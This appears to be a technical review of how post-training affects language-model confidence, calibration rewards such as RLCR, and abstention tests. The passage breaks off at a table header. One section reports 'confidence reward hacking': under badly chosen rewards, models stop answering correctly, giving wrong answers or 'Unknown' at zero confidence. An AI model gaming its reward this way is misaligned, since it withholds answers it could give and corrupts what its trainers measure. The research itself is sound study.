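A reasoning model produces thousands of token probabilities before it reaches an answer, and how useful they are can depend on where an operator reads them. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. They used SFT on a larger model's correct solutions for one, GRPO with a 0/1 reward for another, and on-policy distillation from the same larger model for the third.

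The study's confidence score is the average negative log-probability of the $k$ most likely next tokens. It is high when one token dominates, because the other candidates then have very low probabilities. The score isn't limited to values between 0 and 1, so the study tests ranking, not calibration.

They first tested whether the score, read before the model had written anything, was higher for problems the model went on to solve. They counted a problem as solved if the most common answer across many samples was right. Next, they scored complete solutions and took a majority vote among the 10% with the highest confidence. All figures are averages over four sets of competition problems.

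| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote, all solutions | Majority vote, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the GRPO model's confidence predicted correctness worse than chance. Its AUROC was 0.255 on MATH500, which has 500 problems and is the largest of the four sets, so the model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. A router that used this score to choose a model for each problem would often keep problems the GRPO model would fail. After reasoning, the GRPO model's confidence was the most useful of the four models', and filtering by it raised majority-vote accuracy by 5.4 percentage points.

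By contrast, the distilled model's confidence was most informative at the start, and on the 2024 AIME the model became more confident in its wrong solutions than its right ones later in the reasoning. The SFT model's confidence gap between right and wrong solutions was steadier as it wrote, which made its score useful for stopping bad attempts early. On the 2024 AIME, stopping low-confidence attempts until only 30% of the tokens remained raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%.

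Filtering also discards 90% of the votes, and a smaller vote is usually less accurate. This smaller vote, rather than bad confidence scores, may explain some of the drop in accuracy for the SFT and distilled models. A comparison with a vote among a random 10% would have separated the two effects.

Li and colleagues then used confidence only from the part of each solution where it had looked reliable, which was the last 40% for the GRPO model and the first 60% for the distilled one. With this change, the GRPO model's best filtered vote reached 63.5%, while the distilled model's filtered votes stayed below its plain majority vote. They chose these intervals using the 2024 AIME, one of the four test sets, so the results on the other three are better evidence.

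Voting tests whether confidence can pick the best of several answers to the same problem, but in a cascade, confidence has to identify the problems where a single answer is likely to be wrong. The GRPO model's scores may do both, since they clearly separated its right and wrong solutions across the whole 2024 AIME, but the voting result doesn't establish that they would work in a cascade.

### Why the results differ

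The choice between token confidence and stated confidence doesn't explain the conflicting results. Huang and colleagues found that token confidence became less calibrated, while Yaldiz and colleagues found that it became better calibrated, as measured by ECE. Leng and colleagues found that stated confidence got worse under PPO, while Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between stated confidence and accuracy narrowed under distillation.

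The model's starting point explains more. For an overconfident model, the gap between confidence and accuracy changes by the rise in confidence minus the rise in accuracy. A base model with an ECE of 0.02 has plenty of room to become overconfident, and the post-trained versions in that comparison were also less accurate on the test questions. A model with an average confidence of 0.97 can gain at most three points of confidence, so almost any improvement in accuracy will lower its ECE. Ma and colleagues also started from a post-trained model, Qwen3-8B, but its average confidence of 0.88 on hard problems left room to rise.

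So "RLVR makes calibration worse" and "RLVR lowers ECE" can both be true of models that end up equally confident. Reporting average confidence and accuracy separately would show which of the two had changed.

Fewer of these studies measured how well confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. PPO lowered the AUROC of stated confidence. Xie and colleagues found that DPO lowered average AUROC and GRPO left it unchanged, while Li and colleagues found that GRPO's effect depended on when they read the confidence score. The evidence that post-training makes models overconfident is therefore stronger than the evidence that it destroys the ranking a router relies on.

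Most of the controlled experiments used open models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The GPT-4 plots suggest that calibration can also get worse in a much larger model, but they don't show how its ranking of answers by confidence changed.

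## Training experiments: rewarding calibrated confidence

A right-or-wrong reward takes no account of the confidence a model states, but a developer can add a term that does. Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, it receives

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

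The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward, and the second subtracts the answer's Brier score.

### Why the honest number earns the most

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

Stating a confidence $q$ other than $p$ lowers the expected reward by $(q-p)^2$, so the best report is $q = p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With an answer that has an 80% chance of being right, it earns 0.64 on average by stating 0.8 and 0.60 by stating 0.99. With an answer that has a 50% chance, it would earn at most 0.25 on average.

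The Brier score alone doesn't reward accuracy in this way. An honest report has an expected score of $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of zero both when $p = 1$ and when $p = 0$. A model that gives its best answer with a calibrated confidence of 80% scores −0.16 on average, but it would score 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

Some other proper scoring rules can replace the Brier score if the reward for a right answer is large enough. Let $S(q,1)$ and $S(q,0)$ be the penalties for stating confidence $q$ when the answer is right and wrong, and let $\lambda$ be the reward for a right answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward favors accuracy at every level of confidence if $S(q,1) - S(q,0) \le \lambda$ for all $q$. For the Brier score the difference is $1 - 2q$, which never exceeds 1, so $\lambda = 1$ is just enough. For the logarithmic score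 it is $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0, so no finite reward is enough.

The table shows the expected reward for an honest report under five schemes. A deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 earns 0 under all of them, so a model does better to answer that way wherever an honest report has a negative expected reward.

| Chance that the best answer is right | Right or wrong only | RLCR | Brier score alone | RLCR with the Brier term doubled | Right or wrong plus log score |
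|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.24 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

### RLCR against ordinary RLVR

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from their modified HotpotQA and, separately, on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. The RLCR model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of where it might be wrong, and then states its confidence. The researchers compared it with an RLVR model and with an alternative that needs more compute, in which a second 7-billion-parameter model learns to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right. "Other tasks" are six test sets outside the training domain for the HotpotQA models and five for the maths models.

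| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tested on HotpotQA) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR + classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
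| Maths, RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Maths, RLVR + classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Within the training domain, RLCR removed most of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Outside that domain, the error roughly halved but stayed above 0.20, which is too high to take the model's stated confidence literally.

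RLCR improves ranking by a smaller amount, because the RLVR model's answer-token probabilities already had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA. An operator who can see token probabilities and has labelled examples for recalibration would therefore gain little from RLCR on familiar questions. RLCR helps more on other tasks (AUROC 0.68 against 0.60) and for anyone who sees only the text.

The comparison has a weakness: the RLVR model had not been trained to state its confidence, so the researchers obtained a number by adding an unfinished sentence about confidence to its output. Their further tests indicate that the reward, rather than the written analysis, accounts for most of the improvement. Giving the RLVR model the analysis prompt lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09, and it used 113 tokens per answer instead of 249.

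The maths models' analyses were often generic, so before RLCR training the researchers tried briefly fine-tuning the model on 500 analyses written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. This raised RLCR's AUROC on maths from 0.67 to 0.78, level with the separate classifier. But accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

Another check uses questions with only one right answer. If a model gives different answers across repeated attempts, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 1, so the model could still be highly confident in contradictory answers, though the excess was smaller than the RLVR model's.

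### Rewards that a model can game

Deliberately wrong answers are a practical concern as well as a theoretical one. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the problem confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They study schemes that give a reward of $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one at stated confidence $c$, and work out when a model does best by trying to answer correctly and stating its confidence honestly. It is enough that the scheme is a proper scoring rule and that, at a confidence near 0, a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one.

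They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with schemes that meet these conditions and schemes that don't. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting models. They modified HotpotQA by removing two source paragraphs at random, and the hard questions are those that lost the most relevant material.

| Reward | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | Big-Math, hard |
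|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 65.7% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right or wrong plus log score | 64.7% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | 65.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| RLCR | 65.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |

When trained on the Brier score alone, the model stopped answering correctly. Doubling the Brier term instead made it give up more often on hard questions. Accuracy on the modified HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some of these models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

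Such a reply would be useful behind a router because it works as an abstention and triggers escalation. But the model also abstained on DeepMath's easy problems, more than half of which it could solve when trained with a plain 0/1 reward.

The theory predicts which behavior a reward favors better than it predicts the results of training. Under the doubled Brier term, giving up is the better policy on any question the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly, yet accuracy on Big-Math's hard problems barely changed. A hybrid of the Brier and log scores meets both conditions and so offers no gain from cheating, but it cut accuracy on DeepMath's easy problems from 53.1% to 33.1%.

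Among the schemes that can't be gamed, a developer can choose which kind of miscalibration to punish more. RLCR's penalty of $(q-p)^2$ is symmetric. Tan and colleagues designed others that penalize overstating confidence more than understating it, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned in the expected direction. The plain 0/1 reward produced the most overconfident models, even though the model also had to state its confidence as a number with every answer. An operator who fears confident errors more than unnecessary escalations could choose a scheme that punishes overstatement more.

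### From thresholds to a single reward

Another approach starts from open rubrics, where the question includes the penalty for a wrong answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned such a rubric into a training reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each maths problem, they drew a threshold $t$ at random, stated it in the prompt and deducted $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer.

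This failed, as the abstention rate of their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, hardly changed with the threshold. The model abstained too often at $t = 0$, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at $t = 1$. The researchers attribute the failure to a noisy optimisation problem. The size of the penalty may also have contributed, since an error at a threshold of 0.99 loses 99 points, while a right answer earns only one point more than an abstention.

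Their second version asks the model for a confidence $q$ and lets the system abstain whenever $q$ is below $t$. They rescale the scores to lie between −1 and 1 and average them over all thresholds. As with open rubrics, the average is a version of the Brier score, $2qy - q^2$, which is RLCR's reward in another form.

A third version doesn't require the model to state its confidence. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward an answer will get. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, that prediction estimates the chance that it is right. The researchers use the critic's prediction at the last token of the response.

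All training used maths problems. BeyondAIME contains 100 very hard maths problems, and SimpleQA tests whether calibration transfers to factual questions. Calibration error is measured with a smoothed form of expected calibration error (ECE) that doesn't require grouping answers into bins.

| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
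|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| + PPO, right or wrong only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | – | – | – |
| + PPO, calibrated reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| + PPO, critic as confidence | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

On BeyondAIME, the small model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than GPT-5's did. Wu and colleagues present this as a small model surpassing frontier models, but they had trained theirs to state its confidence on maths problems and had only prompted GPT-5.

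They also had the model state a confidence for each step of its solution, though training graded only the final answer. Multiplying the step confidences leaves individual steps overconfident, because ten steps at 0.8 multiply to 0.11, which is low enough for a solution that is probably wrong. Using the lowest step confidence instead rewards the model for identifying the weakest step. The minimum raised step-level AUROC from 0.617 to 0.788, compared with 0.741 for the product. The product worked slightly better for whole solutions.

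### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that rewards such as RLCR's set two goals against each other. They describe the model's confidence on a question as an average over its possible responses, each with a fixed confidence value $\phi$. They assume that responses with higher values are more often right. If the model is overconfident, improving calibration means lowering the average, and the gradient does this by moving probability towards responses with low $\phi$. Those are more often wrong, so accuracy falls. In symbols, the inner product of the two gradients is

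$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi),$$

where $\ell$ is the calibration loss, $c$ the average confidence and $R$ the correctness of a response. For an overconfident model both factors are positive, so the product is negative and the gradients conflict.

This result concerns a loss that compares average confidence with average accuracy on a question, whereas RLCR scores each answer separately. At a stated confidence $q$, the Brier term alone gives a right answer $q^2 - (1-q)^2 = 2q - 1$ more reward than a wrong one. For an overconfident model that always states 0.9, the difference is 0.8, so the calibration term pushes towards accuracy. It works against accuracy only when $q$ is below 0.5, where the correctness reward outweighs it, since the total advantage of a right answer is $2q$. The result therefore doesn't establish a conflict for RLCR.

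Ma and colleagues propose DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), which trains accuracy and calibration separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, then a marker, then its confidence. Training rewards the tokens before the marker only for whether the answer is right, and the tokens after it only for the stated confidence. The confidence reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among all attempts at the question. If three of eight attempts are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.69 for a right attempt and 0.19 for a wrong one.

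Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. With an equal mix, the target is 0.85 in 70% of cases and 0.35 in the rest. The median minimizes the average absolute distance, so the model does best by reporting 0.85 instead of 0.70.

DCPO nevertheless did well in tests. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with averages over five sets of maths problems.

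| Training | Average accuracy | Average ECE | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 90.4% | 42.5% |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | 88.0% | 40.0% |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 90.2% | 32.8% |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

RLCR was 3.9 points less accurate than the first GRPO row but only 0.9 points less accurate than the second, in which the model also had to state its confidence. Compared with the second row, RLCR was more accurate on three of the five sets and less accurate on the two AIME sets, which are the hardest and have only 30 problems each.

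The best evidence for interference comes from an experiment that removed the separation in DCPO but kept its rewards. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. Coupling therefore worsened both with DCPO's rewards, but the experiment doesn't show that it would do so with the Brier score.

Small losses of accuracy are common, but only one study found a large loss, and the results of the others count against a general trade-off. In the original experiments, RLCR lost less than a point of accuracy within its training domain, even though the base model was badly overconfident and so met the proposition's condition. In the tests of gameable rewards, RLCR was less accurate than the 0/1 reward in nine of ten comparisons, but never by more than about two points. Wu and colleagues used the same reward with PPO and got higher accuracy than with the 0/1 reward on BeyondAIME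 and both AIME sets.

The weaker incentive at low confidence might explain the loss that study found on hard problems. When a model states a confidence of 0.2, a right answer earns only 0.4 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 under a plain 0/1 reward. But GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which cancels much of this difference, and the gains on BeyondAIME are also evidence against this explanation.

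### How far the skill reaches

Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a transferable skill, independent of factual knowledge, because their maths-trained model improved on SimpleQA. Its AUROC there rose from 0.561 to 0.704, which would help a router. Their claim about calibration is harder to accept, because the model got only 5.8% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 0.459, which implies an average stated confidence of about 0.5. They call this error comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini got 54.5% right. The small model had learned to state lower confidence on unfamiliar questions, but its confidence was still far above its accuracy.

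In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) examined what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, the target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. They trained added weights and a linear readout to predict this probability before the model answered, then tested them on topics absent from the training set.

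The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 for stated confidence to 0.73 for the trained readout. Part of that increase comes from the change in how confidence was measured.

The researchers then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers, which is how concentrated its probabilities are on one option, right or wrong. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88 on a scale from 0 (all options equal) to 1.

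| Qwen3.5-9B, correlation of trained confidence with | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly. On medicine, confidence followed the consistency of the model's answers, and the model gave high confidence on many questions it reliably got wrong. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level, although its actual accuracy was often lower.

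Training on arithmetic did not give the models a general ability to detect their own errors. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, their confidence followed consistency too. Across all test questions, confidence resembled consistency more the further a question was from the training data. The models' confidence began to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

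An operator who trains a model's confidence on one domain may therefore gain little in other domains beyond what token probabilities or agreement already provide, and may miss the same repeated errors. The trained signal is still useful on unfamiliar topics because consistent answers are more often right. The experiment left out reasoning, which might let a model notice a conflict before it states its confidence. Reasoning could partly explain why RLCR transfers better, but Yax and colleagues did not test this.

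### Learning to abstain, or learning which answers to show

A developer who cares only about the final decision can train the model to abstain, or leave the model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which of its answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried both with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They scored answers as an open rubric does, but on a different scale. At a threshold $\tau$, a right answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one $-\tau$ and an abstention 0.

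For the first approach, they used this score as the reward in reinforcement learning, in four variants. For the second, they took the original model's P(True), recalibrated it on 500 questions and released an answer only if the result exceeded $\tau$. They also trained a selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, on 8,000 of the original model's answers marked right or wrong. They tested thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on TriviaQA, the source of all the training questions, and on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google.

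| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Errors among answers | NQ-Open: score | Coverage | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| P(True), raw | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| P(True), recalibrated | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
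| Trained selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Recalibrating P(True) turned a negative score on TriviaQA into a positive one without changing the ranking of answers. The selector improved the ranking, raising AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852, so it released more answers with fewer errors.

On NQ-Open, the selector's ranking also improved, from 0.648 to 0.787, but its confidence scores no longer matched its accuracy. At a threshold of 0.65, at most 35% of the released answers should be wrong, but 45.7% were. At 0.85, the limit is 15%, but 33.8% were wrong. Always abstaining would have scored better. Some of those errors may be grading mistakes, since the automatic check accepted only answers that matched a reference list. A person reviewed a sample of 150 responses and found that 40 the check had marked wrong were right. With those corrected, the selector's score on NQ-Open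 rose to −0.004, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Models learned to abstain through reinforcement learning. In an earlier phase of the project, with thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80, models trained with a penalty for errors scored 0.167 points per question higher on TriviaQA than models trained with a 0/1 reward. But the variants that Terven and colleagues compared in the main experiment did not differ reliably, and results varied widely between the three random seeds.

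One difficulty is that the algorithm compares each sampled response with the others for the same question. If all eight samples are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and the comparison cancels out the change. The model can learn how much worse an error is than an abstention only on questions where it already sometimes abstains. The selector avoids this problem because it learns from every answer marked right or wrong. It also took less computing time, 1.9 hours for three training runs against 23.7 hours for twelve. But it trained on four times as many questions, so these results don't show which approach would do better with equal resources.

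## Tests of finished models: confidence and abstention

An operator who can't retrain a model can still tell it the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues used open rubrics to do this with four finished models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran the models in February 2026 on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions.

### A check that cuts errors and lowers accuracy

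The experiment tested whether a benchmark's scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces errors. In this method, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then checks whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

The table shows each model with and without this check, before the researchers added any rubric to the questions. The two published scores are the share of right answers and that share minus the share of wrong answers. The other two columns can be calculated from these scores.

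| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three models and one third for Claude. Claude had already declined a third of the questions, so its remaining errors may have been ones it tended to repeat. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave the check out.

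Even a modest penalty for errors would reverse that. Per 100 questions, the check removed 19 of Gemini's errors and 10 of its right answers, so it raises Gemini's score whenever the penalty is more than about half a point per error. The break-even penalty is lower for the other three models.

### What changes when the question states the rubric

Kalai and colleagues then added the rubric to every question, stating how much credit an abstention would earn. They used thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error. The table gives the scores without and with the check for the two lower penalties. For the two higher penalties, it gives only the scores without the check, as quoted by Moon (2026) in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

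| Model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3, unaided | Penalty 9, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

When the rubric was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The researchers conclude that stating the rubric consistently encourages developers to adopt the check, whereas scoring by accuracy alone discourages them.

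Part of this result comes from scoring with a penalty, whether or not the question states it. At a penalty of 1, the check also raised every model's score when the question didn't mention the rubric. At a penalty of 0, the rubric's instruction was never to abstain, so the researchers changed the check and had the model pick the better of its two answers. This can raise accuracy slightly, but it doesn't reduce errors through abstention. Stating the rubric helps by letting a single system switch between the two procedures.

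Without a stated rubric, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and o4-mini 20.6%, but GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% and o4-mini on only 2.6%. When told that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower accuracy without the rubric came from abstaining more often, not from knowing less.

These figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it answered without being told to guess. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

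At penalties of 3 and 9, every unaided model scored below zero, which is what a model would get by abstaining on everything. If a model answers a share $c$ of the questions and a share $e$ of those answers is wrong, its average score at a penalty of 9 is

$$c\,(1-e) - 9\,c\,e = c\,(1 - 10e).$$

Since $c$ can't exceed 1, Gemini's score of −1.50 means at least 25% of its answers were wrong. For Claude, the minimum is 20%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough.

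The models' ranking also changed with the penalty. Gemini scored best at penalties of 0, 1 and 3 but worst at 9, where Claude scored best. The researchers ran each model with default settings and didn't equalise costs, so the comparison is weak evidence about which developer's methods work better. It does show that an operator can't rely on an accuracy ranking to choose a model when errors are serious.

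### Abstaining more without following the threshold

If a model abstains more after reading a rubric, it may be comparing its chance of being right with the threshold, or it may only be reacting to the word "abstain". Moon designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. It covered 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each family, Moon tested the model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at final release.

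The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. Each prompt contained a question followed by the rule from Kalai and colleagues, for example that the model should abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%. Half of the prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should raise abstention. Even when the prompt contained no rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

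| Final release | Abstention without the line, threshold 0.5 → 0.9 | Abstention with the line, 0.5 → 0.9 | Answers with stated confidence of 0.9 or more | AUROC of P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% → 68% | 97% → 98% | 93% | 0.81 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% → 3% | 82% → 78% | 99% | 0.75 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% → 5% | 95% → 94% | 84% | 0.66 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% → 8% | 92% → 94% | 64% | 0.83 |

Abstention of over 90% leaves little room for a further rise, but this is at most part of the explanation. Four other models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, had more room because they abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions with the line present, yet the higher threshold raised their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

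A model that follows the threshold must also be consistent across thresholds. If it declines a question at 0.5, it must also decline it at 0.9, unless the rule itself changes its estimate of being right. Without the added line, checkpoints broke this requirement on 1.4% to 40.1% of the questions, with an average of 13.5%. Some of these reversals may be noise in the decisions.

With the line, the decisions were almost always consistent. They would count as compliance if the models believed that nearly all of their answers were less than 50% likely to be right. OLMo 3 would have had to believe this about 483 of 500 questions, and when Moon forced it to answer those, it got 32% right. But the models' recalibrated P(True) was more informative than such a blanket belief. On average, it rated their answers to 46% of the questions as more likely right than wrong, and 71% of those answers were right.

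OLMo 3 was tested on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. At a threshold of 0.75, it abstained on 88% of them, but all 24 answers it gave were wrong.

Other changes of wording also had large effects. With prompts that set the same threshold of 0.75, abstention was 24% when the rule listed points for right and wrong answers, 35% and 10% with two paraphrases, and 9% when the prompt also asked for a short reply. It was 55% when the prompt set no threshold and only gave permission to say "I don't know". A single abstention rate reported by an evaluation could therefore reflect how the prompt was worded.

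### When the model is given the probability

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it lacks an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. To test for this, Moon supplied the probability in a forced-choice probe. The model received a question, its own earlier answer, a statement that this answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct, and then the rule. It had to choose between (A) giving the answer and (B) abstaining.

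At 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstains when it is 0.9. At 40% it abstains in both cases, and at 95% it answers in both. Let $g(c,t)$ be the probability that the model chooses to answer when the stated chance is $c$ and the threshold $t$. Moon's measure is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{c\in\{60,70,80,85\}}\bigl[g(c,0.5)-g(c,0.9)\bigr]\;-\operatorname*{mean}_{c\in\{20,40,95\}}\bigl[g(c,0.5)-g(c,0.9)\bigr].$$

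The second term removes any general tendency to answer less under the stricter rule. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

A model that responds gradually to the stated probability scores low on this measure even if its switching points are correct. But the switching points were also inaccurate. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, the probability at which OLMo 3 was equally likely to answer or abstain rose only from 55% to 68%.

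Some models did much better when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers. The final Tulu 3 scored 0.48 on this abstract version and 0.05 on the original, so it could partly apply the rule but mostly failed to when shown its own answer. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the probability in the prompt, so the probe doesn't cleanly test whether those two models can apply a threshold.

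Models that succeeded on the probe didn't necessarily comply either. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 on a smaller set of 20 questions. But with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on real questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

An operator could have a program decide by comparing a confidence score with the threshold. The raw score is a poor basis for this decision, partly because of preference training. On 500 multiple-choice questions, it raised overconfidence in all four model families, by 0.093 on average, and hardly changed accuracy.

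Recalibration can apparently fix this inflation. After Moon adjusted one temperature per model, calibration error was about the same before and after preference training, and AUROC had changed by less than 0.02 throughout. The inflation also didn't worsen the models' own abstention decisions. At a threshold of 0.75, all four families scored better after preference training, though still below zero.

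For the external threshold, each model first answered every question. Moon then recalibrated the model's P(True) on labelled questions from the same set and released the answer only if the recalibrated value exceeded the threshold. The table compares this method with the prompt that offers "I abstain", averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The gain is the method's score minus the score for always abstaining, where a right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns the threshold value.

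| Threshold | Coverage, prompt | Coverage, external | Accuracy of answers, prompt | Accuracy of answers, external | Gain, prompt | Gain, external | Gain, perfect selection |
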